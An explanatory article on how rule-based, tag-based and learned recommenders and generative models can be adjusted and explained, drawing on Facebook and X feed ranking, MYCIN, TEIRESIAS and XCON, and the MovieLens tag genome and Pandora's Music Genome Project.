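# Controlling and explaining rule-based, tag-based and learned recommenders and generative models

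## What it means to control and to explain a system

Recommender systems are programs that choose which posts, films, songs or products a person sees. Generative models are programs that produce new text or images on request. The people who run and use these programs often want to change one behaviour without affecting the rest, and to know why a particular result appeared. Researchers study the first problem as controllability and the second as explainability. How controllable or explainable a program is depends largely on whether its behaviour comes from rules people wrote, labels people attached, or numbers a computer fitted to data.

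In 2010, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Facebook ordered the posts in its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, in which engineers had set by hand how much a photo counted compared with a piece of text. By 2018, Facebook used a model trained on users' behaviour to predict how likely each person was to like or comment on each item, and the separate weights for photos and text were gone. Engineers who wanted fewer photos in the feed could therefore no longer just lower a number, as they could in 2010. But the newer model could favour photos for one user and events for another, which EdgeRank could not do.

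### One request, four kinds of system

Suppose a person asks to see fewer gambling posts and wants nothing else to change.

In a *rule-based system*, behaviour follows from conditions and actions that people wrote down. The *operator*, meaning the company or team that runs the system, can add a rule that leaves out any post containing the word "casino" or "sportsbook". Anyone who reads the rule can work out its effect, including its mistakes: it lets through a bookmaker's post that says "great odds tonight" and removes a news report about a strike of casino workers. *Enabling Intelligent User Control in AI-Driven Recommender Systems* (Konomi, 2026) describes recommenders of this sort for cars and houses, which match a buyer's stated requirements against the attributes and rules of the trade. Buyers can revise their requirements until the results suit them, but someone who knows the trade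 must first define all the attributes and constraints.

A *tag* is a named attribute attached to an item or a user, such as "slow-paced" or "interested in chess". A tag-based recommender matches the tags on items to the tags on users, so the operator or the user can lower the user's interest in "gambling" without changing the other tags. How well this works depends on the tagging. A documentary about probability might be tagged both "mathematics" and "gambling", so lowering the interest in "gambling" may stop the system from recommending it to a user who would watch it for the mathematics.

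A *learned model* is a program whose behaviour is set by fitting numbers to data. The learned models in most feeds are ranking models, which score existing posts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, they do this by estimating how similar users have engaged with similar posts. Such a model need not contain an entry for gambling that someone could turn down. A user who wants fewer betting posts can press "not interested" or stop clicking on them, and the operator can retrain the model on different data. In both cases they supply data, and the fitting process determines how it affects the ranking.

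A *generative model* is a learned model that produces new text, images or item identifiers instead of scoring existing candidates. A person can type a request in ordinary words, including an instruction such as "change nothing else", which makes asking easier than in any other kind of system. But the model processes that instruction with the same fitted numbers as any other input, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will leave everything else unchanged.

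### How training sets a model's behaviour

A learned model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. They start with arbitrary values. The training program takes an example from the data, perhaps a record that a certain user skipped a certain video, and computes the model's prediction. It measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It may repeat this with other examples millions or billions of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the model predicts the next word or piece of a word. People choose the form of the model, the data and the measure of error, but they don't choose the final value of any individual parameter.

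Film ratings give a case small enough to write out. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million ratings by half a million of its users and offered a prize for better predictions. The method that came out on top, matrix factorisation, gives each user a list of numbers (p₁, p₂, …) and each film a list of the same length (q₁, q₂, …), and predicts the rating as

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

Training adjusts both lists until the sums are close to the ratings users gave, and the same sums then predict ratings for films a user hasn't rated. If the first position measured how funny a film is and the second how informative, a user with the list (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.9 with a pure comedy (1, 0) and 0.1 with a pure lecture (0, 1). An *embedding* is a list of this kind that a learned model uses to represent a user, an item or a word. In a real model the positions have no names. As the Knight First Amendment Institute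 points out, the method can discover genres from ratings alone, but it gives them opaque identifiers instead of labels like "comedy".

A *scoring weight* is a number that people choose to set how much one predicted action counts in a ranking formula. It is different from a parameter, though engineers often call parameters "weights" too. The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses scoring weights to rank its main feed. According to X (2026)'s own account of the code, a learned model predicts the probability that the viewer will like a post, reply to it, report it and so on, and the formula multiplies each probability by its scoring weight and adds the results. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X published in August 2026, puts the scoring weight of a like at 0.5 and that of a reply at 5. On those figures, a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply would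 add 0.05 and 0.10 to a post's score. The scoring weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to the number of likes and replies the post has already received.

An operator can change a scoring weight in a minute and state exactly what the change does to the formula, but changing a weight is of little use for the gambling request. Scoring weights apply to actions, not subjects, so a heavier penalty on "not interested" would lower the ranking of anything the model predicts people will dislike, whether or not it is about gambling.

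### Who makes the change, and where

*Controllability* is how far an operator or a user can bring about a chosen behaviour with the means available to them. *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides users' control of search and recommendation into explicit and implicit kinds. Users exert explicit control by stating what they want through questionnaires, buttons or plain language, and implicit control through their behaviour or by editing their history. Operators can do more because they have access to the program's internals.

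| What changes | Who can usually change it | For the gambling request |
|---|---|---|
| Code, including rules and scoring weights | Operator | A filter that drops posts with certain words or tags |
| Training data | Operator, and users indirectly through what they click | Deleting old clicks on betting posts, then training again |
| Parameters | Operator | Further training on examples in which gambling posts rank low |
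| Inputs | User and operator | A prompt, a press of "not interested", an edited history |

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model. *Steerability* is controllability through inputs alone, without changing the parameters, and it is usually the only control a user has. Operators of generative models can also use activation steering, which doesn't fit any single row of the table because it changes the intermediate numbers the model computes while it runs but not its stored parameters.

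The rows also overlap in practice. A click on a betting post is an input to the next ranking, and it may become training data for the next version of the model. JOPR finds both routes in X's code, where the model combines a viewer's recent behaviour with a stored embedding of that viewer. If the viewer stops clicking on betting posts, the recent behaviour changes at once, but the stored embedding changes only when the operator updates it. Even a user's own list of muted words works only because the operator wrote a filter to read it. Shen and colleagues reserve the term "controllable learning" for systems that can adapt to a new request without retraining, which is narrower than controllability in general and demanding for most feeds.

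### Three tests of an adjustment

A *targeted adjustment* is a change meant to alter one behaviour and leave all others unchanged. To judge one, it helps to ask whether the target can be reached, whether the size of the change matches the request, and what else changes.

An output is *reachable* if some available input would produce it. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) take this notion from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines, and point out that most methods for directing generative models assume the desired outputs are reachable. They count a system as controllable over a set of outputs only if every output in the set is reachable from every starting point. For the gambling request, the starting points would include a person whose whole history is poker. An output can be reachable even if nobody knows which input would produce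 it.

The size of the change is easiest to judge when the request contains a number. A request for "fewer" gambling posts leaves a wide range of acceptable results. But if 10 posts in every 100 concern gambling and the person asks for half as many, the feed should have 5. A feed with 8 has changed too little, and one with none has changed too much. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) calls such errors miscalibration.

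Where one measures a change also matters. The Knight First Amendment Institute simulated a post spreading through a network under a simplified form of demotion, which made each user somewhat less likely to see the post in their feed. Reducing that likelihood by 10% hardly affected how many people the post reached, while reducing it by 20% cut its reach tenfold. The exact figures come from a toy model and are not meaningful in themselves, but they illustrate how an operator can change the code by precisely the intended amount and get an effect of a quite different size in the world.

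A *side effect* is a change in a system's behaviour that the person making an adjustment did not ask for. Removing five posts from a feed leaves five places that something has to fill, so it is impossible to literally change nothing else. A fairer standard is that the remaining posts keep their order and the next ones move up. If the person also sees less football without having asked for that, it is a side effect. People find side effects only where they look for them, so Chang and colleagues scored rewritten texts on several attributes at once, such as length and formality. Side effects persisted in their tests even when the prompt included an instruction to change nothing else.

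Operators have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2018, Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" ranking formula to show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from brands and media. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that by 2019 the company had realised widely shared posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content, and posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach.

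### Traces, post hoc explanations and faithful explanations

Suppose the same person asks why a particular betting post appeared. A *trace* is the record of the steps a program executed to reach an output. In a rule-based feed, the trace might show that the post contained no muted word, that the viewer follows its author and that the post was two hours old. A reader can check each step against the written rules.

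A learned model can also produce a trace. The operator could keep a complete and accurate log of every multiplication, but it would be a very long list of operations on unlabelled numbers, and nobody could learn from it why the post appeared. Operators therefore turn to a *post hoc explanation*, an account of an output produced afterwards by a separate method. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats this as the usual recourse when people cannot understand the model directly. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, fit a small, readable model to imitate the large one near a single case.

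Because the explanation comes from a separate method, it can be wrong about the model. A *faithful explanation* identifies what actually caused the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. One of their examples is a program that learns from human-written explanations to write a justification for each of a model's decisions. The justifications may convince readers, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model reached its decisions. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and trusts the explanation.

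*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the feed's explanation is "because you follow football accounts", reading it should help an observer predict what happens to betting posts once the person unfollows those accounts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the test must be able to refute the explanation. Some explanation methods produced the same output after researchers replaced a model's parameters with random values, so those methods cannot have been explaining anything about the model.

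Successful prediction is good evidence that an explanation is faithful, but not proof. If nearly everyone who follows football accounts also clicks on betting posts, an explanation that names football will predict recommendations well even if the clicks caused them, until someone varies one without the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that every available test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that different tests may capture different aspects of it. It seems best to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

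Explaining one output is also different from explaining a system's general behaviour. A small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, can serve both purposes because a person can read all of it and see how it treats every case. For a large model, an explanation of why one betting post appeared may reveal little about when gambling posts appear in general. Users mostly ask about a single post, but an operator planning a targeted adjustment needs the general explanation, because the side effects will appear in cases nobody has asked about yet.

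### Rules and learned parts in one system

Most deployed systems mix rules with learned parts. In the version of its feed that X documented in May 2026, rule-based filters first remove posts from blocked authors and posts with words the viewer has muted. A learned model then predicts the viewer's actions, and scoring weights combine the predictions. Another rule lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and a final filter removes spam and violent material. If a viewer mutes "casino", a rule removes posts containing that word, but the rank of a betting post without it depends mostly on the learned model. Comparing rules with learned models therefore often means comparing parts of the same product.

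The components also depend on each other. A rule that drops gambling posts needs some way to recognise them. It can rely on keywords, which are crude, human taggers, who are slow, or a learned classifier (a model that sorts posts into categories), which works at scale. With a classifier, the rule is still readable, but the trace ends at a score such as "gambling: 0.83", and explaining that score means explaining a learned model. Outsiders may not be able to trace a decision even as far as the score. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that in August 2026 X began to let some users see which labels on their accounts and posts could limit their reach, but kept private the learned systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

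## MYCIN and XCON: expert systems built from written rules

An *expert system* is a program that applies rules collected from specialists to the problems those specialists handle. Researchers at Stanford University began one of the first, MYCIN, in 1972. It advised doctors on blood infections and later meningitis. MYCIN asked about the patient, worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. People wrote every rule and chose every number in it, so a trace of its reasoning never ended at an opaque score, as a trace of a feed's filter does when the filter relies on a learned classifier. XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), also consisted of written rules, but it had thousands of them and they changed constantly.

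### A rule and a consultation

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print MYCIN's Rule 009. In plain words it reads:

> If the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

"Gram-negative" describes how a bacterium reacts to a laboratory dye. The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, the rule author's judgement of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combines them as a + b(1 − a). For example, certainties of 0.6 and 0.5 give a combined certainty of 0.8. Further supporting evidence can raise the total towards 1 but never past it.

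MYCIN applies its rules by *backward chaining*. It starts from the question it has to answer and looks for rules whose conclusions would answer it. If a rule has a condition that MYCIN can't yet check, that condition becomes a new question, which MYCIN handles the same way. When there are no rules for a question, it prompts the doctor for the answer.

In one consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the main question is the identity of an organism. Rule 009 fails because the organism is rod-shaped. Rule 003 might identify it but needs to know its category, meaning the family of bacteria it belongs to. Rule 037 can supply the category. It gives strong evidence for the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, if the organism is gram-negative, is a rod, can grow with or without oxygen, and did not infect the patient in hospital. MYCIN has already established the first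 three conditions and has no rule for the fourth, so it asks the doctor whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The chain is:

identity → Rule 003 → category → Rule 037 → caught in hospital?

If the doctor types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN prints Rule 037 and separates the conditions it has established from the one still open. A second WHY moves one step back towards the main question and prints Rule 003. The command HOW moves in the other direction and shows the evidence behind a condition. MYCIN cites Rule 027 as evidence that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and the doctor's own answer to question 11 as evidence that it is gram-negative.

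MYCIN reads these answers off its *history tree*, a trace it builds during the consultation. Each entry holds a question, the rules MYCIN tried when answering it, and the condition that caused each failed rule to fail. Rule authors built all the rules from a library of 60 standard components, each with a template for turning it into English. The doctor therefore reads a translation of the rule that actually ran, whereas a language model's account of its own reasoning is newly generated text. MYCIN's explanation is faithful because of how the program works, so nobody has to test it against the program's behaviour. However, programmers wrote the knowledge of how MYCIN chooses and tries rules into the explanation routines by hand, so changing that procedure later could make some explanations wrong until someone updated the routines as well.

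A doctor can also ask why MYCIN did not reach a particular conclusion. In one example, a doctor asks why it ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN searches its rules, finds that only Rule 033 could have concluded streptococcus, and reports that this rule requires a round organism. It can give a complete answer because it can search every relevant rule. If it skipped a rule to avoid circular reasoning, it can report that too and list the steps of the circle.

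### Correcting a wrong conclusion

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let medical experts correct MYCIN's rules themselves, even if they couldn't program. To demonstrate it, Davis deleted one rule from MYCIN, ran a patient's case and played the part of the expert. MYCIN listed two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. Davis told TEIRESIAS that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were missing.

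TEIRESIAS began with *Pseudomonas* and displayed Rule 184, which had put it on the patient's list. This rule gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* when the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen and its category is unknown. Davis accepted the rule, but said the category should have been known, since the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have established this and marked the condition on which each had failed. Davis judged that both rules were correct and that neither should have succeeded here, so the fault was a missing rule. Deleting Rule 184 would have removed *Pseudomonas* from this patient's list, but also from the lists of patients whose organism really does have an unknown category.

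Davis typed the missing rule in English: if the patient has primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere) and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misread his two conditions as four, and he corrected the error. It also compared the draft with existing rules on the same subject. Those rules usually included where the organism had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposed adding the condition that it had entered through the gut, as it had in this patient. Davis agreed, and the result became Rule 383.

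Davis had read three existing rules and written one new one. When TEIRESIAS reran the case using the answers it had stored, all three errors were gone. Rule 184 no longer fired because MYCIN could now work out the category. Another rule, which had failed when the category was unknown, now produced *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

The session was easier than many real repairs would be, because Davis had planted the fault himself and knew that a single rule would fix it. He thought the method best suited to the later stages of building a system, when only one or a few rules are missing. The new rule repaired three conclusions, but it might also change how any rule that uses the organism's category behaves for other patients, and TEIRESIAS had rerun only this patient's case. Davis acknowledged that he had only briefly considered how a new rule affects the rest of the rule base. The condition about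 the gut might also be too narrow, since TEIRESIAS took it from a single patient.

### What the trace leaves out

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, tried to use them for teaching in a program called GUIDON, and was surprised by how little they helped medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. For a six-year-old, the trace can show that this rule fired and that the patient's age satisfied it. It can't show the reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, because nobody had recorded that in MYCIN. Wallis and Shortliffe similarly point out that MYCIN's rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, a drug of another class, omits the fact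 that the two reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

A doctor who knows that the rule against giving tetracycline to children is meant to prevent stained teeth can break it when an infection might kill the child and the drug might cure it. MYCIN has no record of the reason for the rule and applies it as written. Someone could add an exception for such cases, but would first have to learn the reason from a source outside the program.

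This gap would be hard to fill completely. Clancey found that doctors who believed and followed a rule often couldn't say why it was correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. A justification also has no natural stopping point, and the one for tetracycline could continue down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey's solution was to connect each rule to something the reader already understands. His demonstration program related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the symptoms. For a rule that links alcoholism to meningitis, the program explained that drinking can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs.

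MYCIN tried the rules for a given question in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a student asked why MYCIN had considered one possibility before another, often the only true answer was that its rule had a lower number. But rule authors did choose the order of the conditions inside a rule, and sometimes used it to control the conversation. The alcoholism rule requires the patient to be over 17 and then requires the patient to be an alcoholic. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but it looks like medical evidence. An editor who removed it because age seemed irrelevant to the diagnosis could cause MYCIN to ask that question about children.

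Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which keeps medical knowledge separate from the strategy for using it. One strategy rule directs the program to consider the common causes of a disease, and a later rule directs it to pursue the unusual ones. NEOMYCIN's classification of diseases identifies the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, so the later rule can be used for other diseases too. NEOMYCIN also asks broad questions before narrow ones. For example, it asks whether the patient's defences are weakened before it asks whether the white blood cell count is low. It can now explain the order of its questions by citing the strategy, but it still does not store the reasons why its medical rules are true.

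To achieve this clarity, Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to work out what individual conditions were for. Clancey's retrospective, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), points out another drawback of making everything explicit. If the authors replace the advice to ask general questions first with the exact circumstances in which to do so, the program needs more information before it can act and may fail to apply the advice where it would have helped.

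Clancey could find the disguised age condition because he could read the rule, so his criticism is not a reason to make systems less readable. He also credits MYCIN's simple, uniform format with making the program quick to build and test. But he recalls that by 1978 he and a colleague no longer thought of rules as modular and independently changeable, and had come to see a rule base as something people must design and maintain as a whole.

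### XCON and the cost of changing thousands of rules

DEC sold computers as collections of parts, and someone had to check that each order was complete and plan how the parts would fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed a rule-based program called R1 to do this, and DEC began using it at the start of the 1980s under the name XCON. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Wright (1993) considers the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid to be the program's most serious drawback.

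Much of this work would have been necessary even if every rule had been perfect when written. Wright cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge in the program changed each year. When DEC introduced a new disk drive or cabinet, correct rules about the old ones could become incomplete or wrong.

The edits were a problem because there were so many and because they began to interact. Unlike MYCIN, XCON works forwards. It finds a rule whose conditions hold for the computer as configured so far and carries out that rule's action. This changes the configuration, and so can change which rules apply next. If several rules apply at once, the program chooses those that match the newest facts, and breaks ties in favour of rules with more conditions. A rule's conditions can therefore affect when it runs as well as whether it runs.

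Suppose one rule places a disk drive in any free slot, and another, which has one more condition, reserves a slot for a tape drive. When both match the same facts, the tape rule runs first because it has more conditions. Then a programmer adds two conditions to the disk rule so that it no longer applies to a new model. The disk rule still applies to all the older models, but it now has more conditions than the tape rule, so it runs first and may take the last slot, even though the tape rule hasn't changed and both rules still look correct.

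The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 400 rules have about 80,000 pairs and 6,200 rules have about 19 million. Very few pairs of rules will interfere with each other, but a programmer who changes one rule has to know which others it might interfere with.

DEC responded with a new rule language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), and began to write XCON's successor in it. Programmers assign each rule to a named part of the configuration task and to a step within that part, such as proposing possible actions, rejecting some of them or carrying one out. They write the order of the steps into the program, so it no longer depends on how many conditions each rule has. In the example, programmers could put the reservation of slots in an earlier step than the placing of drives, and adding conditions to the disk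 rule would not change that order. They would also have fewer rules to check after an edit, because a rule competes mainly with others in the same step. NEOMYCIN had applied much the same remedy to medicine, with decisions about order stated separately from the individual rules.

RIME could make each edit safer, but DEC's new products would still require just as many edits. While programmers were still writing the new version, Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier it might be to maintain. Their work therefore suggests that RIME could help, but doesn't show that it lowered costs.

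MYCIN and XCON show that written rules are easy to change as long as they are few and independent, because the person changing one can then find every other rule the change affects. Davis needed to read only three rules to find his missing one. With 6,200 rules, XCON's programmers could no longer count on the rules being independent and had to design that independence into the language. The two systems differed in more than size, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of XCON's trouble came from the number of rules alone.

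## Recommendation by tags: the MovieLens tag genome and Pandora

XCON's programmers struggled because a change to one rule could alter when other rules ran. A tag-based recommender avoids this problem by scoring every item with one short formula, in which each tag adds a separate amount. Two well-documented examples are MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota created in 1997, and Pandora, an American music streaming service. Both began with labels that people attached by hand and later used learned models to fill in missing labels.

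### Scoring films by three tags

The recommender keeps two lists of numbers over the same tags. The user's profile records how much the person likes each tag, and the item's profile records how strongly each tag applies to the item. The simplest score multiplies the two lists tag by tag and adds the results:

score = (liking for tag 1 × relevance of tag 1) + (liking for tag 2 × relevance of tag 2) + …

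Matrix factorisation uses the same sum, but here every position has a name. Suppose a user's likings are 0.8 for "action", 0.6 for "violent" and 0.4 for "funny", and the user then lowers "violent" to 0.1. Three invented films would score as follows:

| Film | Action | Violent | Funny | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-chase film | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| Gangster film | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
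| Heist comedy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Each film's score drops by 0.5 times its relevance for "violent". The gangster film loses 0.45, the car-chase film 0.25 and the comedy 0.05, so the comedy moves from last place to first. A film with no violence would keep its old score.

The new first choice has less action than the old one, although the user didn't ask for that. If the most violent films in a catalogue also tend to have the most action, lowering "violent" will reduce the amount of action across the whole list. The user can change one number without changing the others, but this can't separate qualities that usually occur together in the films.

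Many systems use the cosine instead of the plain sum. The cosine divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. This prevents a film from scoring well just because many tags apply to it strongly. In the example, the comedy and the car-chase film would have nearly equal cosine scores of about 0.87 after the change. How much an adjustment changes the recommendations therefore depends partly on the formula the designers chose.

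Users who fill in their own profiles don't always know what to enter. Sen, Vig and Riedl (2009), in *Tagommenders*, asked 995 MovieLens users how much they would like films with particular tags, and 28% of the answers were "unsure". The recommender can instead infer how much a user likes a tag from their average rating of films with that tag, giving more weight to films the tag fits well. Someone who gave five stars to *Shrek*, *Pinocchio* and *Toy Story* would get a high score for "animated".

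Such inferences can be wrong, but a named tag makes the mistake easy to find and correct. In *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces*, Vig (2010) imagines a user, Fred, who has rated many zombie films highly because he saw them as a child, but who no longer cares for them. With a tag profile, Fred could tell the system that he has lost interest in zombies.

### Pandora's analysts

At Pandora, trained musicians tag the songs. The company's founder, Tim Westergren, conceived the Music Genome Project to recommend music by its musical qualities instead of its sales. Pandora's *About The Music Genome Project*, written after about eight years of this work, describes analysts who typically had a degree in music theory, composition or performance. They assessed up to 400 characteristics of each song, such as how complex the harmony is and whether the singer sounds gruff or breathy.

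According to the University of Virginia's Scholars' Lab, Westergren boasted that when Pandora recommends a song "we don't even know how popular it is". This helps unknown bands, because Pandora can recommend a band's first song as soon as an analyst has described it. Collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the behaviour of people with similar tastes, can't recommend the song until some people have listened to it.

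The drawback is the amount of labour the analysis takes. In Pandora's *What is the Music Genome Project?*, one of the analysts says that 2.2 million songs have been analysed in 20 years, while the catalogue contains tens of millions. At that rate, analysing 20 million songs would take about 180 years. Pandora's experts therefore choose which songs matter most, and its data scientists extrapolate from the analysed songs to others. In its earlier description, the company had ruled out any automated extraction of musical data.

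Pandora's choice of songs also depends on a learned model. IEEE Spectrum's *How Machine Learning Is Reinventing the Way We Discover Music* describes a machine-learning algorithm that combines the analysts' attributes with listeners' preferences. An analyst can precisely correct the label for a singer's voice, but the effect on the ranking depends on how the model has learned to use that label.

Even a perfect set of labels would leave out some of the reasons people like a song. The Brooklyn Rail's *Feature Creeps* (2014) objects that the list of attributes that might make someone want to replay a song is "effectively infinite". Suppose a listener loves a singer's slight hesitation before each chorus, and Pandora has no attribute for it. The listener can't ask for more songs with that hesitation, and an explanation built from Pandora's attributes can't mention why they like the song. A learned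 model might pick up the pattern from listening records, but it would have no name for it.

People also disagree about which labels apply. Pandora tries to limit this with precise definitions, training and a second analysis of some songs. MovieLens lets users invent tags, and they had created 13,558 different ones by the time of Sen and colleagues' study. Some tags overlap, such as "animated" and "animation", which were both applied to *Toy Story*. A user who lowered one might leave the other still raising the film's ranking. Other tags are of little use to anyone but their creators, such as "sure thing", which one user in the study considered a poor tag.

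### The tag genome

MovieLens users also left out many tags that fit a film. For instance, nobody had tagged *The Last of the Mohicans* as "historical", although it is set in the eighteenth century. An ordinary tag is either present or absent, so it can't show that one film is more violent than another.

Jesse Vig, Shilad Sen and John Riedl addressed both problems with the *tag genome*, a table that scores the relevance of every tag to every film from 0 to 1. The *Tag Genome Data Set README* from GroupLens, the research group that runs MovieLens, lists 9,734 films and 1,128 tags. That makes about 11 million scores, far too many for people to enter, so a learned model computed them from users' tags, ratings and written reviews.

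To train an early version, the researchers had MovieLens users rate more than 50,000 film-tag pairs from 1 to 5. Vig reports that the best model's predictions differed from these ratings by 0.85 points on average, which is equivalent to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example above, an error of 0.2 in the car-chase film's relevance for "violent" would change its original score by 0.12, three times the gap between it and the gangster film. The published table may be more accurate than this early version, though GroupLens warns that its values may be slightly less accurate for very obscure films.

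The tag genome is therefore only partly like a set of written rules. Anyone can read that a film has a relevance of 0.5 for "violent" and calculate what lowering that tag will do. But the 0.5 comes from a learned model, like the gambling classifier's score of 0.83, rather than from a rule someone wrote. If operators can see that a relevance value is wrong, they can overwrite it and change only that film's score, which they can't do with a model's parameters.

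A learned relevance can also reflect who likes a film instead of what is in it. In earlier work, Sen and colleagues measured how closely people's liking for each tag matched their ratings of each film, and listed the strongest matches where no user had applied the tag to the film. The list included "documentary" for *An Inconvenient Truth*, which is correct, and "will smith" for *Armageddon*, which Will Smith is not in. Presumably people who like his films tend to like *Armageddon* too. Such a match could help predict ratings, but a user who lowered the weight of the "will smith" tag to avoid the actor could lose a film he isn't in.

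### What users made of tags

Vig and his colleagues used tags to explain recommendations in a feature they called Tagsplanations. A user might read, for example, that MovieLens recommends *Fargo* because the film is quirky and the user likes quirky films. In their study, each participant saw several versions of the display. The versions showed the tags' relevance to the film, the user's inferred liking for the tags, or both, and sorted the tags in different ways. More than 80% of those who judged the best version agreed that it helped them understand why MovieLens had recommended the film, decide whether they would like it and tell whether it suited their mood.

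Participants also judged explanations of films they had already seen, and over 80% agreed that the explanation was good given what they knew of the film. These results show that people found the explanations useful and plausible, but not that the explanations were faithful. MovieLens based its recommendations on ratings, and Tagsplanations added the tags afterwards to connect the user with the film. The user may well like quirky films, but that may not be why MovieLens recommended *Fargo*. If a recommender ranks films by the tag formula, the same kind of explanation can show the actual terms of the sum that determined the ranking.

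Participants preferred subjective tags such as "funny" and "poignant" to factual ones such as "documentary", which people can check. This makes disagreement harder to avoid, because people may never agree on whether a film is funny.

Movie Tuner, a later feature of MovieLens, let users request films with tags. A user could start from a film such as *Pulp Fiction* and ask for something similar but less violent. The program then looked for films that were noticeably less violent but still similar to *Pulp Fiction* overall. It needed both conditions because, as Vig points out, someone who made this request would probably be unhappy with *The Sound of Music*. Requiring similarity limited unwanted changes in a film's other qualities, but the program could only return a good answer if the catalogue contained one. The user could also lock one request and add another, such as more action.

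The researchers released Movie Tuner in July 2010 and randomly assigned users to one of four versions, which differed in how they chose films and which tags they displayed. In the first three weeks, 1,600 people viewed it, and 700 of them made 7,000 requests. A longer, seven-week trial covered 2,531 users. The early figures show that many people were willing to steer by tags, but a count of requests doesn't measure whether they found the resulting films less violent.

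In *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations* (2015), Harper and colleagues tested a control on MovieLens that didn't use tags. Users could adjust how much a film's popularity and recency counted alongside its predicted appeal. Users with these controls rated the resulting recommendations much more positively, and they chose quite different settings from one another. They might have liked the recommendations more partly because they chose the settings themselves, but the variety of settings suggests that no single default would have suited everyone.

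### Accuracy against collaborative filtering

To find out whether using tags reduces accuracy, Sen and colleagues compared several tag formulas with collaborative filtering on 1.7 million film ratings. They hid 30% of the ratings and had each method rank the films whose ratings were hidden. They counted how many of the top five films for each user had received four stars or more from that user. For methods that also predicted star ratings, they measured the average error.

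| Method | Top-five films rated four stars or more | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tag sum | 53% | No star prediction |
| Tag sum plus popularity | 77% | No star prediction |
| Fitted tag formula | 83% | 0.584 |
| Matrix factorisation | 80% | 0.555 |

A random order also scored 53%, so the plain sum did no better than chance. This version inferred users' preferences from behaviour such as clicks and searches, without using their ratings. The sum might do better with preferences that users state themselves. Adding each film's popularity raised the result to 77%, but that was not statistically different from the result of listing films by average rating, which ignores individual taste.

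The fitted tag formula did best at choosing films, though matrix factorisation was better at predicting the exact rating. The fitted formula has a separate equation for each film, in which a learned parameter sets how much a user's liking for each tag raises or lowers the predicted rating. The equation is still short enough to read, but users can no longer guess the effect of lowering their liking for "violent" from how violent the film is. The parameter for "violent" can be negative even for a violent film, in which case lowering the liking would raise the film's score. Some of the simpler fitting methods that Sen and colleagues tried produced large numbers that looked wrong to them.

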